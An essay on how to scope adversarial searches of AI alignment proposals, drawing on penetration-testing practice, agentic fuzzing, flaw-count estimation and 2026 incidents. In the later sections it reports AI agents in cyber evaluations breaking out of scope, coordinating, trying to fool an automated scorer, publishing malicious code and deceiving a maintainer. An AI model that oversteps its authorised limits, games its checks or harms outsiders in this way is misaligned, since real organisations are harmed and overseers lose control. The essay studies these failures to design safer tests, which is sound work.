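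Other work from 2026 leaves it unclear how reliable these forecasts are. Angell and colleagues report that their more efficient estimates of each query's risk can predict average and worst-case harm on unseen queries. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) studied the tail index, a related statistic that describes how quickly extreme values thin out. Disturbing a model's inputs seemed to raise its tail index by 0.28 in a test with 2,000 prompts, but the difference was 0.009 with 30,000. A standard check of fit on the smaller sample did not reveal the problem.

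Developers who trained a reporter for the diamond vault could measure how likely it was to miss each staged theft and extrapolate to rarer thefts. But the forecast would omit tampering that nobody had thought to stage, for the same reason that it missed the rare prompts. If the proposal exists only as text, developers have no elicitation probabilities to measure.

### A log of scenarios

Park and Yun (2026), in *Agentic Fuzzing*, count something closer to the objections a breaker would raise. Their system, AFuzz, searches for mistakes in a program's logic that may never cause a crash. It starts from bugs that people have already found, and AI agents do the work in four stages:

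1. One agent studies an old bug and writes down its root cause.
2. Another looks for places in the code where the same mistake might occur, and states a hypothesis about each.
3. A third writes and runs test programs to see whether the hypothesis is right.
4. A fourth repeats the successful tests and rejects false alarms.

Similar old bugs lead to similar hypotheses, so the agents would often investigate the same thing twice. Park and Yun prevent this with scenario coverage, a log of every pair of location and hypothesis explored so far. Before the third stage, AFuzz checks the log for earlier entries in the same file within 20 lines of the new one. If it finds any, it uses a small language model to check whether the hypotheses are really the same. In one case, an agent proposed overflowing a 16-bit counter through the exception-handling code. The log already had an entry for overflowing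 that counter by another route, so AFuzz dropped the proposal.

Park and Yun ran AFuzz for about a month on V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. It found 40 bugs, three of which others had already reported. V8's developers had fixed 28 of the 40 by the time the paper appeared, and Google paid $35,000 in bounties for four. Google already fuzzes V8 continuously, and a conventional fuzzer that Park and Yun ran for 72 hours found no bugs.

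It is less clear that avoiding overlap helped. Park and Yun compared three orders for working through the old bugs: choosing the most dissimilar next, taking the newest first, and picking at random. They ran each order once with a budget of about $1,000 and once with 100 old bugs.

| Order | New scenarios ($1,000) | Bugs found ($1,000) | New scenarios (100 old bugs) | Bugs found (100 old bugs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
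| Most dissimilar | 99.0% | 2 | 94.4% | 3 |
| Newest first | 83.2% | 1 | 80.0% | 2 |
| Random | 90.2% | 2 | 90.7% | 6 |

Choosing dissimilar bugs produced the least repetition, but a random order found at least as many bugs. Park and Yun acknowledge that the counts are too small to show which finds more.

The scenario coverage percentages in the table are the share of proposed scenarios that the log did not already contain. Despite the name, they do not measure the share of all scenarios AFuzz could have searched, because nobody knows how many there are. They are closer to a discovery probability than to branch coverage, and they depend on what the agents propose.

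A log entry for one investigation that found nothing is also only weak evidence that the location is safe. Park and Yun reran the search for each of 21 bugs that their agents had found, five times from the same starting point. The most successful design found the bug again in 32 of 105 attempts, and never found six of the 21. Some of the failed attempts may have ended before the agent reached the right hypothesis, so an agent that is already looking at a flaw could be less likely to miss it.

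AFuzz is expensive, so Park and Yun could afford to process only about 750 of their 3,146 old bugs. At three levels of effort, the agents found 3, 2 and 4 bugs when they had old bugs to start from, and 1, 1 and 0 when they had none. Park and Yun also warn that a design that suits current models may not suit the next ones.

For an alignment proposal, a location could be a step in the argument, and a hypothesis could be a way for that step to fail. Published counterexamples such as the human simulator would replace the old bugs. A log would at least keep many AI breakers from submitting the human simulator in different wordings. But AFuzz's agents confirm their hypotheses by running code, while somebody would have to judge each hypothesis about a written proposal.

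### Assumptions against kinds of failure

Measuring coverage requires a finite list to count against. For a written proposal, the natural list is the assumptions it rests on, since a false assumption undermines the argument. Pairing each assumption with each general kind of failure gives a grid, where each cell holds one possible test case. The grid below illustrates this for the builder's first vault proposal, which is to train the reporter on easy scenes.

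| Assumption | False from the start | Fails on new scenes | Fails under the AI's search | Fails without a visible sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The predictor tracks the diamond | It predicts images without tracking objects | It loses the diamond in unfamiliar rooms | The search favours plans whose effects it predicts badly | The predicted video is still accurate |
| Reviewers label scenes correctly | A reviewer mistakes a fake for the diamond | Developers add harder scenes and reviewers make more mistakes | Training scenes come from plans that the AI chose because they look good | No better record exists to check the labels against |
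| Training produces the direct translator | Wrong labels reward the human simulator | The human simulator believes a doctored video | The search finds the few scenes that fool a mostly honest reporter | Both reporters agree on every scene people can check |
| "Still there" has a clear meaning | The predictor has no variable for a diamond | A plan grinds the diamond to powder inside the vault | The search finds plans that pass on a technicality | Reviewers mean different things but agree on all training scenes |
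| A "no" from the reporter stops the plan | The plan starts before the answer arrives | Guards ignore the reporter after many false alarms | The search splits a theft into steps that each pass | Nobody records the alarms that guards overrule |

The grid's main use is to show where nobody has looked. Breakers who find the human simulator interesting may write many variations of it and never ask what happens after the reporter outputs "no". With the grid, they can see that the last row is empty.

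The coverage percentage is less trustworthy. Each of the grid's 20 cells has a test case, so coverage is 100%, but filling them involved no deep search. A cell can hold many different failures. The plain human simulator and the thorough one that checks a hundred camera weaknesses both belong in the third row under "Fails on new scenes", but a proposal might withstand one and not the other. The cells also differ in importance. Developers could add the missing record of overruled alarms in an afternoon, whereas Christiano and colleagues built much of their report around the human simulator.

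The greatest weakness is in the rows, because a proposal's writer can list only the assumptions they have noticed, and the most dangerous one may be one they took for granted. It would help to have someone else draw up the list before the search begins, and to publish it alongside the percentage. The number of separate attempts and the judge's verdicts would be more informative than a tick in each cell.

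### Estimating the total from two breakers

A grid does not show how many flaws remain undiscovered. Software inspectors have used a method from wildlife biology for this, called the Lincoln-Petersen estimate. Two breakers, A and B, examine the same proposal separately. Suppose A finds n_A flaws, B finds n_B, and m are on both lists. B has then found a fraction m/n_A of A's flaws. If B is no better at finding A's flaws than any others, B should have found about the same fraction of all N flaws, so n_B/N ≈ m/n_A. Rearranging gives

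N ≈ n_A × n_B / m

If A finds 12 flaws, B finds 10 and 6 flaws are on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. Together they have found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different flaws, so about 4 remain to be found.

Now suppose A and B are two copies of one model. They still find 12 and 10 flaws, but because they tend to notice the same things, 9 of those flaws are found by both. The formula gives 12 × 10 / 9, or about 13. They have found 13 different flaws, so the search appears complete. If the true total is still 20, they have missed 7.

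Results from two unrelated breakers can mislead in the same way, because some flaws are easier to find than others. Suppose a proposal has ten obvious flaws, which each breaker finds with probability 0.9, and ten subtle ones, which each finds with probability 0.1. On average, each breaker finds ten flaws, 8.2 of which the other also finds. The formula then gives a total of about 12, but there are actually 20, and about eight remain unfound, nearly all of them subtle.

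The estimate also depends on who decides that two objections are the same. Objections are harder to match than crashes at the same line of code, because two written arguments may overlap only in part. In the first example, a judge who counted five shared flaws instead of six would estimate a total of 24, with seven still to find, while one who counted seven would estimate about 17, with two still to find.

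There is good evidence that different AI models make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, against 33% for random choices. In another set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, against about 13% for random choices. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between accurate models from different companies. A developer who uses a second strong model from a competitor may therefore gain less independence than expected.

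*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found an even stronger effect on legal questions, where models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

That last figure is encouraging for a search, because a search needs only one breaker to find the flaw and a judge to recognise it, while a vote needs most models to be right. Some of the 98.4% must be luck, since 15 guesses at a multiple-choice question will often include the right answer. A judge may also miss the one good objection among many bad ones. Still, adding breakers can be worthwhile even when their errors are too similar to support an estimate of what remains. Both studies measured wrong answers rather than overlooked flaws, so neither provides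 a correction for the formula.

### Failures outside the list

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Slocum, Palan and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI-HuggingFace*, asked whether existing alignment tests could have foreseen this. They divided the incident into four kinds of behaviour:

- writing files to shared infrastructure without permission
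- asking other agents for help
- sharing solutions and ways round security with other agents
- using what others had shared to reach outside systems

Slocum and colleagues say that standard alignment tests do not measure most of these behaviours, and that AI safety researchers had not flagged them as especially worrying. This is their judgement, and they did not survey every developer's tests. If they are right, a developer could have filled every cell of its test grid and learned nothing about most of the behaviours that mattered.

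They then built simplified copies of the four situations and ran several publicly available models 64 times in each. The first task required internet access, which the models didn't have. GLM 5.2 tried to get round the restriction in all 64 runs. It expressed reservations about hacking in only two, and went ahead in both. But in 47 runs it expressed concern that making up the missing data would be deceptive. A test for fabricated data could have given a reassuring result on runs in which the model was attacking the network.

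Listing the right behaviour would not have been enough either. Requests for help from other agents were rare in the original set-up, but became much more common when Slocum and colleagues added a sentence telling the model that it had been trained to collaborate. A tester who didn't think to add that sentence might have recorded a pass. Slocum and colleagues say they succeeded by hand only because they knew what they were looking for.

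Slocum and colleagues also gave an AI auditor a general description of each behaviour and let it invent its own scenarios. The auditor produced all four behaviours, though requests for help took far more computing than the rest. Letting a reviewing agent learn from earlier attempts cut the computing needed for an 80% chance of producing requests for help by a factor of 2.2. This suggests that AI breakers can fill in a row once somebody has named it. The names all came from an incident that had already happened, and the researchers leave open how to anticipate the next one.

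The incident also involved a combination of failures, some of which were not very serious alone. Testing one cell of a grid at a time would miss this. In the vault, a few wrong labels might do little harm if somebody reviewed the alarms that guards had overruled, and the missing record might not matter if the labels were right, but both failures together could let a theft go unnoticed. The vault grid has 20 cells, which form 160 pairs that involve two different assumptions and 640 sets of three that involve three.

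## How is a penetration test scoped?

Penetration testers also face more combinations of weaknesses than they can try, so they agree on a goal with the client, such as reading customer records, and look for any chain of weaknesses that leads to it. The agreement also limits where they may look, how, and for how long, which affects what they find.

### From contract to retest

The agreement has two parts. The scope states what the testers may test, by what means, with what access and for how long. The rules of engagement state how the testers must behave, when they must stop and whom they must tell.

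The Penetration Testing Execution Standard (PTES) is a widely available guide to setting a test's scope and rules. According to its *FAQ*, security practitioners started it in early 2009, so it is not an official standard despite its name. PTES's *Pre-engagement Interactions* recommends separate meetings for the scope and the rules, because discussing them together easily becomes confusing.

The table shows a short agreement for Fernhill, an imaginary online pharmacy.

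| Item | What Fernhill and the testers agree |
|---|---|
| Goal | Find out whether an attacker could read prescriptions or alter an order |
| Targets | The website, the server behind the customer app, and the head-office network |
| Exclusions | The card-payment company's systems and the warehouse robots |
| Permitted methods | Scanning, guessing passwords, exploiting flaws, and sending deceptive emails whose wording Fernhill has approved |
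| Forbidden methods | Overloading live servers, changing real orders, and approaching staff at home |
| Access | None for days 1–4; then two customer accounts, one pharmacist account, the source code and network diagrams |
| Time | 15 working days; any extra work needs a new signed agreement |
| Emergency contacts | Two engineers and a director at Fernhill, all the testers and their manager, each reachable day and night by two routes |
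| Stop conditions | A live service slows down or fails, the testers see signs of a real intruder, or they reach a system outside the scope |
| Evidence | A log of every step, and screenshots that show access without showing patients' details |
| Report and retest | A report within 10 working days; the testers check the repairs within 60 days of delivering it |

Before attacking anything, the testers confirm that Fernhill owns every address on its list, because a mistake could lead them into a hospital's network. Someone with authority at Fernhill then signs a permission to test, which states the scope and acknowledges that testing can make systems unstable. Under PTES, no testing may start until this permission is signed.

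During the test, the two sides meet briefly every day to discuss plans, progress and problems. They also need the emergency contacts. A test looks like an attack, so somebody has to tell the night staff when the testers set off an alarm. The testers also have to reach an engineer quickly if a server fails.

The evidence rule is needed because the testers must prove that they could read the prescriptions, but they shouldn't have patients' records on their own machines. PTES compares this to proving that you opened a vault without taking the money. A screenshot of the database's structure or of the files' permissions is usually enough.

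Fernhill's engineers then repair the flaws, and the testers try the same attacks again. PTES recommends setting a deadline for this retest, because testers often promise a retest to win a contract and then can't collect their fee until they have done it. The retest is the only part of Fernhill's contract that checks whether the repairs work.

### Access, time and exclusions

Testers who start with no access imitate an outsider most closely, but they spend much of their time learning how the system is set up. After four days, Fernhill's testers might know only which servers face the internet and what software they run. With the source code, they could go straight to the function that decides who may open a prescription. PTES says that full or partial access may be worth more to a client than none. It also suggests giving testers a list of known flaws, so that the client doesn't pay to have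 them found again.

More access makes it harder to judge what an outsider could have done. A flaw the testers found in the source code is real, but Fernhill won't know whether an attacker without the code would have needed a week or a year to find it. So the days without access come first. NIST recommends this order when the same people test from outside and inside, because they might otherwise use knowledge that an outsider wouldn't have.

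The level of access testers need also depends on which attacks the system has to withstand. If Fernhill wants to know whether a dishonest pharmacist could read every patient's file, the testers need a pharmacist's account. NIST describes internal tests of this kind, in which testers usually start with an ordinary user's privileges and try to gain an administrator's.

Fernhill's testers estimated 12.5 days and added 20% to reach 15, as PTES's practitioners advise, in case part of the network goes down or a serious flaw leads to a series of meetings. But any time limit steers testers towards flaws that are quick to find, while an attacker can take as long as an attack requires. A tester with 15 days will sensibly try ten attacks that take a day each before one that takes three weeks, and will probably never try the long one.

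Pricing can make this worse. PTES gives the example of a client who pays $100,000 for a test of 100 network addresses, or $1,000 per address. If another client wants one critical application tested at the same rate, the testers earn only $1,000 for much more work on a single address, which gives them a reason to be less thorough. Neither the number of addresses tested nor the number of lines covered by a fuzzer measures how thoroughly they were searched.

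Fernhill excludes the payment company's systems because only that company can authorise an attack on them. It also excludes the warehouse robots because a mistake could injure someone. Both exclusions are reasonable, but an attacker would ignore them. If the easiest route to the prescriptions runs through the payment company, this test can't find it. A similar gap appears when another firm hosts a client's website. PTES warns that a test of the web application won't reveal flaws in the machines it runs on, and those flaws may still let an attacker in.

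Testers can sometimes work around an exclusion. For example, they could test how Fernhill's website handles overloading by attacking an identical copy that no customers use. If no workaround exists, the report should at least list the exclusion so that readers don't assume the untested part passed.

### Threat-led tests of banks

In the European Union, certain banks and other financial firms must undergo "threat-led" penetration testing at least every three years, according to the European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025). The testers imitate attackers who might plausibly target the firm, and they attack the live systems it uses to serve customers. This kind of test follows an attack through the firm's people, procedures and technology, whereas an ordinary penetration test often examines a single system.

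The legal requirements are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), and the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) gives more practical guidance. For a bank, the test goes through six stages:

1. The bank lists all its critical or important functions, such as processing payments, and gives a reason for including or excluding each one. For the systems behind them it sets "flags", which are objectives for the testers, such as altering a payment record. The bank's management and the public authority that oversees the test both approve the document.
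2. An outside firm researches the bank as an attacker would, looking for leaked passwords, revealing posts by employees and information for sale on criminal sites. It proposes attack scenarios, and the bank chooses at least three. At most one may involve a speculative threat rather than one based on known attackers.
3. The testers write a plan that lists permitted and forbidden techniques. They may not deliberately interrupt critical functions or add systems from outside the scope without authorisation. The ECB also wants contracts to forbid blackmail, threats and bribery.
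4. The testers attack for at least 12 weeks and report their progress every week.
5. The testers deliver their report within four weeks of the end of the attack. Within ten weeks, the bank's defenders deliver theirs, and the two sides replay the attack together.
6. The bank writes a plan to repair each shortcoming, including an analysis of its root cause.

The bank's defenders don't know about the test until the attack phase is over. A small control team manages the test, and some of its members are senior enough to stop a false alarm from reaching the police. The team can halt the test at any time if it fears damage.

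This secrecy lets the bank see how its staff respond on a normal day. But NIST notes that testers in a secret test have to work slowly to avoid notice. They normally get in through the most basic weaknesses and leave many others unfound. If Fernhill mainly wants a long list of flaws to repair, it should tell its IT staff about the test.

Twelve weeks is long for a penetration test, but a real attacker may prepare for months and has no legal or ethical limits. The control team can therefore give testers who are stuck a "leg-up", which is help that lets them continue. If the testers spend four weeks failing to get past the bank's email filter, the team might give them access to an employee's computer and record that it did so. The bank learns that the filter held for four weeks, and it can use the other eight to find out what would happen if the filter failed. The ECB advises against leg-ups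 that hand over a flag or switch off a security control, since the testers would learn nothing about the defence they skipped.

The ECB acknowledges that testers may not attack every function in scope, because they follow the chosen scenarios. A bank's list of ten functions in scope therefore shows only what the testers were free to attack. Under the reporting rules, the testers must list the flags they failed to reach and the methods that didn't work, and the final certificate must identify any function in scope that the test left out.

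### The Flaw Hypothesis Methodology

Even a well-written scope leaves testers to decide where to look first. The System Development Corporation, an American software company, developed the Flaw Hypothesis Methodology for this while testing its clients' computers. Linde, who worked there, described the method in 1975, and Weissman's *Security Penetration Testing Guideline* later called it the best available practice. The guideline was for a US government rating scheme that required penetration testing for its B2, B3 and A1 ratings. UC Davis still taught the method in May 2026, in *ECS 153A, Computer & Information Security & Privacy I* (2026).

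It has five steps:

1. Study the design. The testers learn how the system works and how people operate it, and compare it with other systems.
2. List suspected flaws. Ideas come from old weaknesses in similar systems, inconsistencies where two parts of the system meet, and unusual or prohibited commands.
3. Rank the list. The ATIS's *flaw hypothesis methodology* entry, in a telecommunications glossary, gives three criteria: how likely the flaw is to exist, how easy it would be to exploit, and how much control it would give.
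4. Test the suspicions. The testers think each one through, check it against the documents and code, and try it on the running system if they still need to.
5. Generalise. When they confirm a flaw, they ask whether it is one example of a wider mistake. If it is, they return to the second step and look for other examples.

At Fernhill, the testers might suspect that a customer can open another patient's prescription by changing a number in the web address. They would put this near the top of their list because the mistake is common, takes a minute to test for and would expose private records. A flaw in the encryption software would expose far more, but it is unlikely and could take weeks to find, so they would put it near the bottom and may run out of time before they reach it.

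### Breaking the Michigan Terminal System

*A Penetration Analysis of the Michigan Terminal System*, by Hebbard, Fishman and colleagues, describes how a graduate class of twelve ran a penetration test on their university's operating system, which had about 25,000 user accounts. The computing centre invited the attack and gave the students the internal documents and the program code, because it had designed the system to withstand users who had read both. The students excluded physical break-ins and tricks on staff from the test. Their main goal was to read or change files they had no permission to use.

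They spent the first few weeks learning how the system worked. One of the flaws they then found concerned the way a user's program asked the operating system for a service, such as reading a line from a file. The program supplied a list of addresses in memory where the system should put the results. Before writing anything, the system checked that each address lay in the user's own part of memory. But the list lay there too, so one result could overwrite another entry in the list. The attack worked as follows:

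1. The students asked for a line from a file, which made the system return the line's number and its length.
2. As the address for the line number, they gave the location of the list entry that held the address for the length.
3. The system checked the list and found that every address was permitted.
4. The system wrote the line number into that entry. The students had chosen a number that matched an address in a protected area, so the entry now pointed there.
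5. The system wrote the length of the line to the protected address. The students had also chosen the length, so they had put a value of their choice where no user should be able to write.

The protected area held each user's identity and privileges, along with the protection system's settings. An attacker who changed one particular bit could turn the protection off and then take over the machine.

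This discovery also changed how the students ranked their other suspicions. They concentrated on finding more ways to write to the protected area, and dropped any attack that required already being able to write there. For example, they spent little time on the input and output code, because a user would have to escape the memory protection before attacking it directly. That code had often been a weak spot in other systems. Hebbard and colleagues say that this ranking saved many tedious hours. It was sensible, but it relied on the students correctly understanding which parts of the system depended on which.

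Generalising from the flaw also uncovered several other routines that made the same mistake of checking the addresses once and then using them after they could have changed. If the computing centre had repaired only the routine for reading lines, an attacker could have used one of the others.

### Attacking a design on paper

Most of this method needs only documents, so it suits a target that nobody has built. The Michigan students first thought a suspicion through, then checked it against the manuals and code, and used the computer only if the question was still open.

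A breaker could find the human simulator in the diamond-vault proposal this way. The breaker reads the proposal, suspects that a reporter could get full marks by predicting what reviewers will say, and confirms this on paper by comparing the two reporters on the training scenes. The breaker then generalises the problem to any proposal that rewards agreement with people who see only the video, so hiring more reviewers or rewording the question wouldn't solve it.

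Ranking possible flaws is harder for an alignment proposal. Testers of operating systems could use earlier break-ins to estimate how likely a flaw was, but a breaker has few comparable cases. The breaker also has no equivalent of the short program the students used to confirm the address-list flaw.

The generalising step may be the most useful to borrow. UC Davis' *ECS 235A, Computer and Information Security* (2025) teaches that a penetration study is useful for its documentation and conclusions, which show whether a kind of flaw is endemic, and not for whether the attack succeeded. This partly answers the objection that finding and patching single flaws never makes a system secure. A developer who learns that a whole family of proposals fails for one reason can stop writing them.

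### One tester or several

The Michigan class divided into three groups, each responsible for part of the system, with one student managing the project. The groups met every week and kept written reports of every suspected flaw, confirmed or not, so they could see which areas somebody had already checked. Hebbard and colleagues say that no team can be sure of having found all the flaws, or even a given fraction of them, so they aimed to give every part of the system balanced attention. Once they understood how important the protected area was, all three groups worked on ways to reach it, each using what it knew about its own part of the system.

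When the budget is fixed, adding testers leaves less time for testing, because each one has to learn the system. Suppose each tester needs three days to learn Fernhill's systems. One person working for 15 days has 12 left for testing. Three people working five days each have two left, or six in total. The extra people are worth hiring only if their different ideas make up for the lost six days. This is more likely if they bring different skills than if they have all had the same training. Fewer days are lost if the system is quicker to learn, which is a reason to give a larger team good documentation at the start.

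Using different techniques can matter as much as using different people. NIST recommends combining techniques because no single one gives a complete picture of a system's security. For example, a scanner can check thousands of machines for known flaws, but a person has to read the firewall's rules to see whether they match the company's policy on internet use.

For threat-led tests, the European Commission normally requires an external team of at least three: a manager with five years' experience and two other testers with two years each. Some financial firms may use their own employees if the authority approves, but they must bring in external testers for every third test. Employees know the systems but may share the assumptions of the colleagues who built them. These regulatory minimums don't show how many more flaws a second or third tester would find.

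## What should the scope be when the tester is an AI?

The right scope depends on what the AI does. If it runs commands on live or simulated computers, the scope has to keep it away from systems that the client has no right to attack. If it only reads an alignment proposal and writes objections, the scope has to specify which objections count.

### Three tests that reached outsiders

In July 2026, three organisations discovered that AI agents had targeted outsiders during security tests. The agents were supposed to break into practice targets, usually to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. The testers had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the most a model could do.

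The largest incident was the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes it mainly to an internal research model comparable in scale to the company's public model GPT-5.6 Sol. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, studied the agents' messages and reasoning for its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Anthropic then checked its own tests and published the results in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The third case happened at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which describes it in its *Incident Report*.

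| | OpenAI's test | Anthropic's tests | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Tens of thousands of agents | 141,006 runs reviewed | 122 runs of seven models |
| Targeted outsiders | About 700 agents | 6 runs | 10 runs |
| Instructions | Use only the vulnerability named in the task | This is a simulation with no internet access | No ban on deceiving people or acting online |
| Internet access | Blocked, but agents broke through | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
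| When it happened | 10–13 July | From April | 25–28 July |
| When the tester found out | 20 July | 24 July | 28 July |

OpenAI's agents ran code in 41 places in Hugging Face's live data service and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. Anthropic's agents got into three organisations' systems, and in the worst case reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. AISI catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions. In the most serious, an agent invented several people to persuade an open-source project's maintainer to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

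The counts don't give comparable failure rates. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had found a way to exchange messages, so they influenced one another. In AISI's test, nine of the ten runs were among the 43 that Mythos 5 made, and the other was among GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. But most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind.

### The written scope

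Anthropic's instructions to the agent were wrong about its internet access and set no limits on where to look for the flag. In four runs, the agent couldn't reach its practice target, a fictional company, and attacked a real company with the same name instead. Anthropic thinks the agents would probably have stayed offline if the prompt had explained which systems were in scope.

The Hugging Face incident shows why a clear prompt may not be enough. OpenAI's agents were told to use only the named vulnerability, or they would fail the task. METR quotes one agent's reasoning: "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Many other agents noted that the attack was out of scope but joined in anyway.

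The agents also tried to get round the rule. They had worked out how to generate the flags, but expected an automated scorer to read their records and reject a flag obtained by the wrong route. So they looked for ways to fool the scorer, and attacked Hugging Face partly to learn how the scorer worked. An AI classifier found this motive in 97 of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, though METR didn't check the classifier's work closely. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never switched on such a check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

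Impossible tasks made the problem worse. OpenAI's test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved. OpenAI found that these 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. AISI had a similar problem, because errors in some prompts led agents to believe that they could succeed only by leaving the scope. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, a secondary account, traces the problem to a setting that marked the intended entry point as forbidden. However, AISI also saw unsanctioned actions in runs with correct instructions.

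Fernhill's testers could call an engineer if the contract forbade the only way into a server. An AI tester needs a similar option, such as a way to report that a task looks impossible and stop without losing points.

Better instructions may also reduce bad conduct. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that agents' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software that customers get. Those instructions encourage a model to stay within bounds. But OpenAI changed the software and the instructions together, so the experiments don't show how much the instructions helped.

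### The agents' conduct

An order to leave real systems alone works only if the agent can tell which systems are real. The three models in Anthropic's incidents handled this differently:

- Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four of its runs that the company was real, and none of the runs stopped for that reason. In two, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems. It had written beforehand that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.
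- An internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. By then it had scanned about 9,000 targets and broken into one.

Anthropic sees a possible sign that newer models behave better, but cautions that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison.

Mythos 5 was also inconsistent about what was real in AISI's test. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes the agent's reasoning that it was more likely that the year was 2026 and the code-sharing site GitHub was real. The agent still seems to have treated the developers it targeted as part of the test. A list of permitted addresses would be a safer rule than "attack only simulated systems", because an agent can follow the list without deciding what is real.

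One of OpenAI's agents called the Hugging Face attack malicious and refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to private data, and the agent that had proposed it dropped the idea. But of the 533 agents already active on the message board when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined the attack.

METR searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that thought of alerting a person and found between three and six. None of them alerted anyone. Some wrote that reporting wasn't their task or that they had nobody to tell, although they hadn't looked for a way to report. Rules of engagement for an AI should therefore name a human contact and provide a working way to reach them, though it is unknown whether these agents would have used it.

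### The technical boundary

Of the three, only OpenAI's agents broke through a barrier, by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in a shared internal service. There had been warnings. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity, and staff traced it to the same kind of test but advised that the run did not need to stop. After an outage, OpenAI took the compromised service offline on 5 July, repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again the next day.

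Fernhill's contract listed conditions for stopping the test. Similarly, OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. It is also extending automated monitoring of models' reasoning and actions, and has cut network access and put high-risk agents in more isolated virtual machines. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the claim after studying the incident and learning what to look for.

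Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. It plans to check its contractors' systems more rigorously, monitor transcripts continuously and train models further on this kind of conduct. AISI will require a specific reason for giving agents internet access, watch tests as they run, and check that each task has a solution within its scope. In general, it holds that containment should not depend on the model's compliance.

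### A scope for reading a proposal

A breaker that only reads can work on an isolated computer, which removes most of these dangers. But without an agreed scope, it and the proposal's writer could argue endlessly about whether an objection is fair. The scope has to settle six things:

- The version of the proposal. In the vault game the builder changes strategy after losing a round, so an objection to one version may not apply to the next.
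- The assumptions that the breaker must grant. Otherwise it can always suppose that somebody has bribed the guards.
- Whether a failure must be likely or merely possible. The Alignment Research Center accepts a possible one. A developer who wants to use the method next month also needs to know whether ordinary training would produce it.
- The abilities of the trained model. An attack that relies on physics unknown to humans is a fair objection only if the model could discover that physics.
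- The failures that are already known, so that the breaker doesn't submit the human simulator again.
- The form of the report, so that a judge can find the step under attack and check it.

The table shows a specimen scope for the builder's second vault proposal, in which a trusted operator stages and labels the training scenes.

| Item | What the developers and the breaker agree |
|---|---|
| Question | Could training go as planned and still produce a reporter that says "yes" when the diamond has gone? |
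| Version | The operator proposal, with its text frozen until the search ends |
| Granted | Operators label scenes honestly, the code runs as written, and the predictor keeps track of the diamond |
| Open to attack | Everything else, including the claim that training produces the direct translator |
| Standard | A possible failure needs a consistent scenario. A likely one also needs evidence that ordinary training would lead to it |
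| The model's abilities | It knows all published science and can discover facts that no human knows |
| Known failures | The plain human simulator, and the thorough one that checks every camera weakness people know about |
| Permitted means | Reading, calculation, and small experiments on a computer with no network connection |
| Report | One page giving the step attacked, the scenario, the wrong answer, the reason training allows it, and a change that might prevent it |
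| Limits | 50 attempts. "I found nothing" is an acceptable result |
| Questions | The breaker may ask a named person about unclear terms, and must say so if the scope contradicts itself |

Under this scope, a breaker could attack the claim that training produces the direct translator. Every training scene has an operator in it, so the reporter might learn to give the true answer when an operator has staged the scene and the reviewers' answer otherwise. This reporter would get a perfect score in training. If the AI later swapped the diamond for a fake as part of its own plan, without an operator, the reporter would answer "yes".

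The report would count as a possible failure. To show that the failure was likely, the breaker could train a small reporter on staged scenes and test it on unstaged ones whose outcomes the experimenters know. The breaker might suggest adding unstaged scenes to the training, though the developers would then need another way to label them correctly.

A judge might still call this a duplicate, since the reporter acts as a human simulator on the unstaged scenes. But if the operator used a trick that no reviewer could detect, the known human simulators would get some of the operator's scenes wrong, while this reporter would get them all right. The list of known failures should therefore define when two failures count as the same. One workable rule is that a report is new if the fix for the known failure would not fix the reported one.

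### Too narrow or too loose

This specimen has a serious gap because its scope excludes the thorough human simulator, which already defeats the operator proposal. Fifty attempts could produce no valid report even though everyone involved knows the proposal is broken. The final report should list the excluded failures next to the result, as a penetration tester's report should list the systems that nobody tested.

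The granted assumptions can leave failures unfound in the same way. The specimen includes the assumption that the predictor keeps track of the diamond, which rules out the published objection that the predictor may have no variable for a diamond. Christiano and colleagues' standard also excludes some cases, because the reporter's answer has to be unambiguously wrong. If a plan grinds the diamond to powder inside the vault, people could disagree about whether the diamond is "still there", so an objection based on that plan might fail even though the owner has lost the diamond.

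If the scope is too loose, the breaker can submit objections that would rule out any proposal. For example, it might say that a sufficiently clever AI could persuade the developers to switch the reporter off. This may be true, but it applies equally to every method that leaves people in charge, so it doesn't help a developer choose between those methods or improve this one.

It would be a mistake for a judge to reject every general objection, though, because an objection that defeats a whole family of proposals is more useful than one that defeats a single version. The judge could ask the breaker to name a proposal that would escape the objection, or a change that would answer it. The human simulator objection passes this test, because a proposal that didn't train on human judgements of the video would avoid it.

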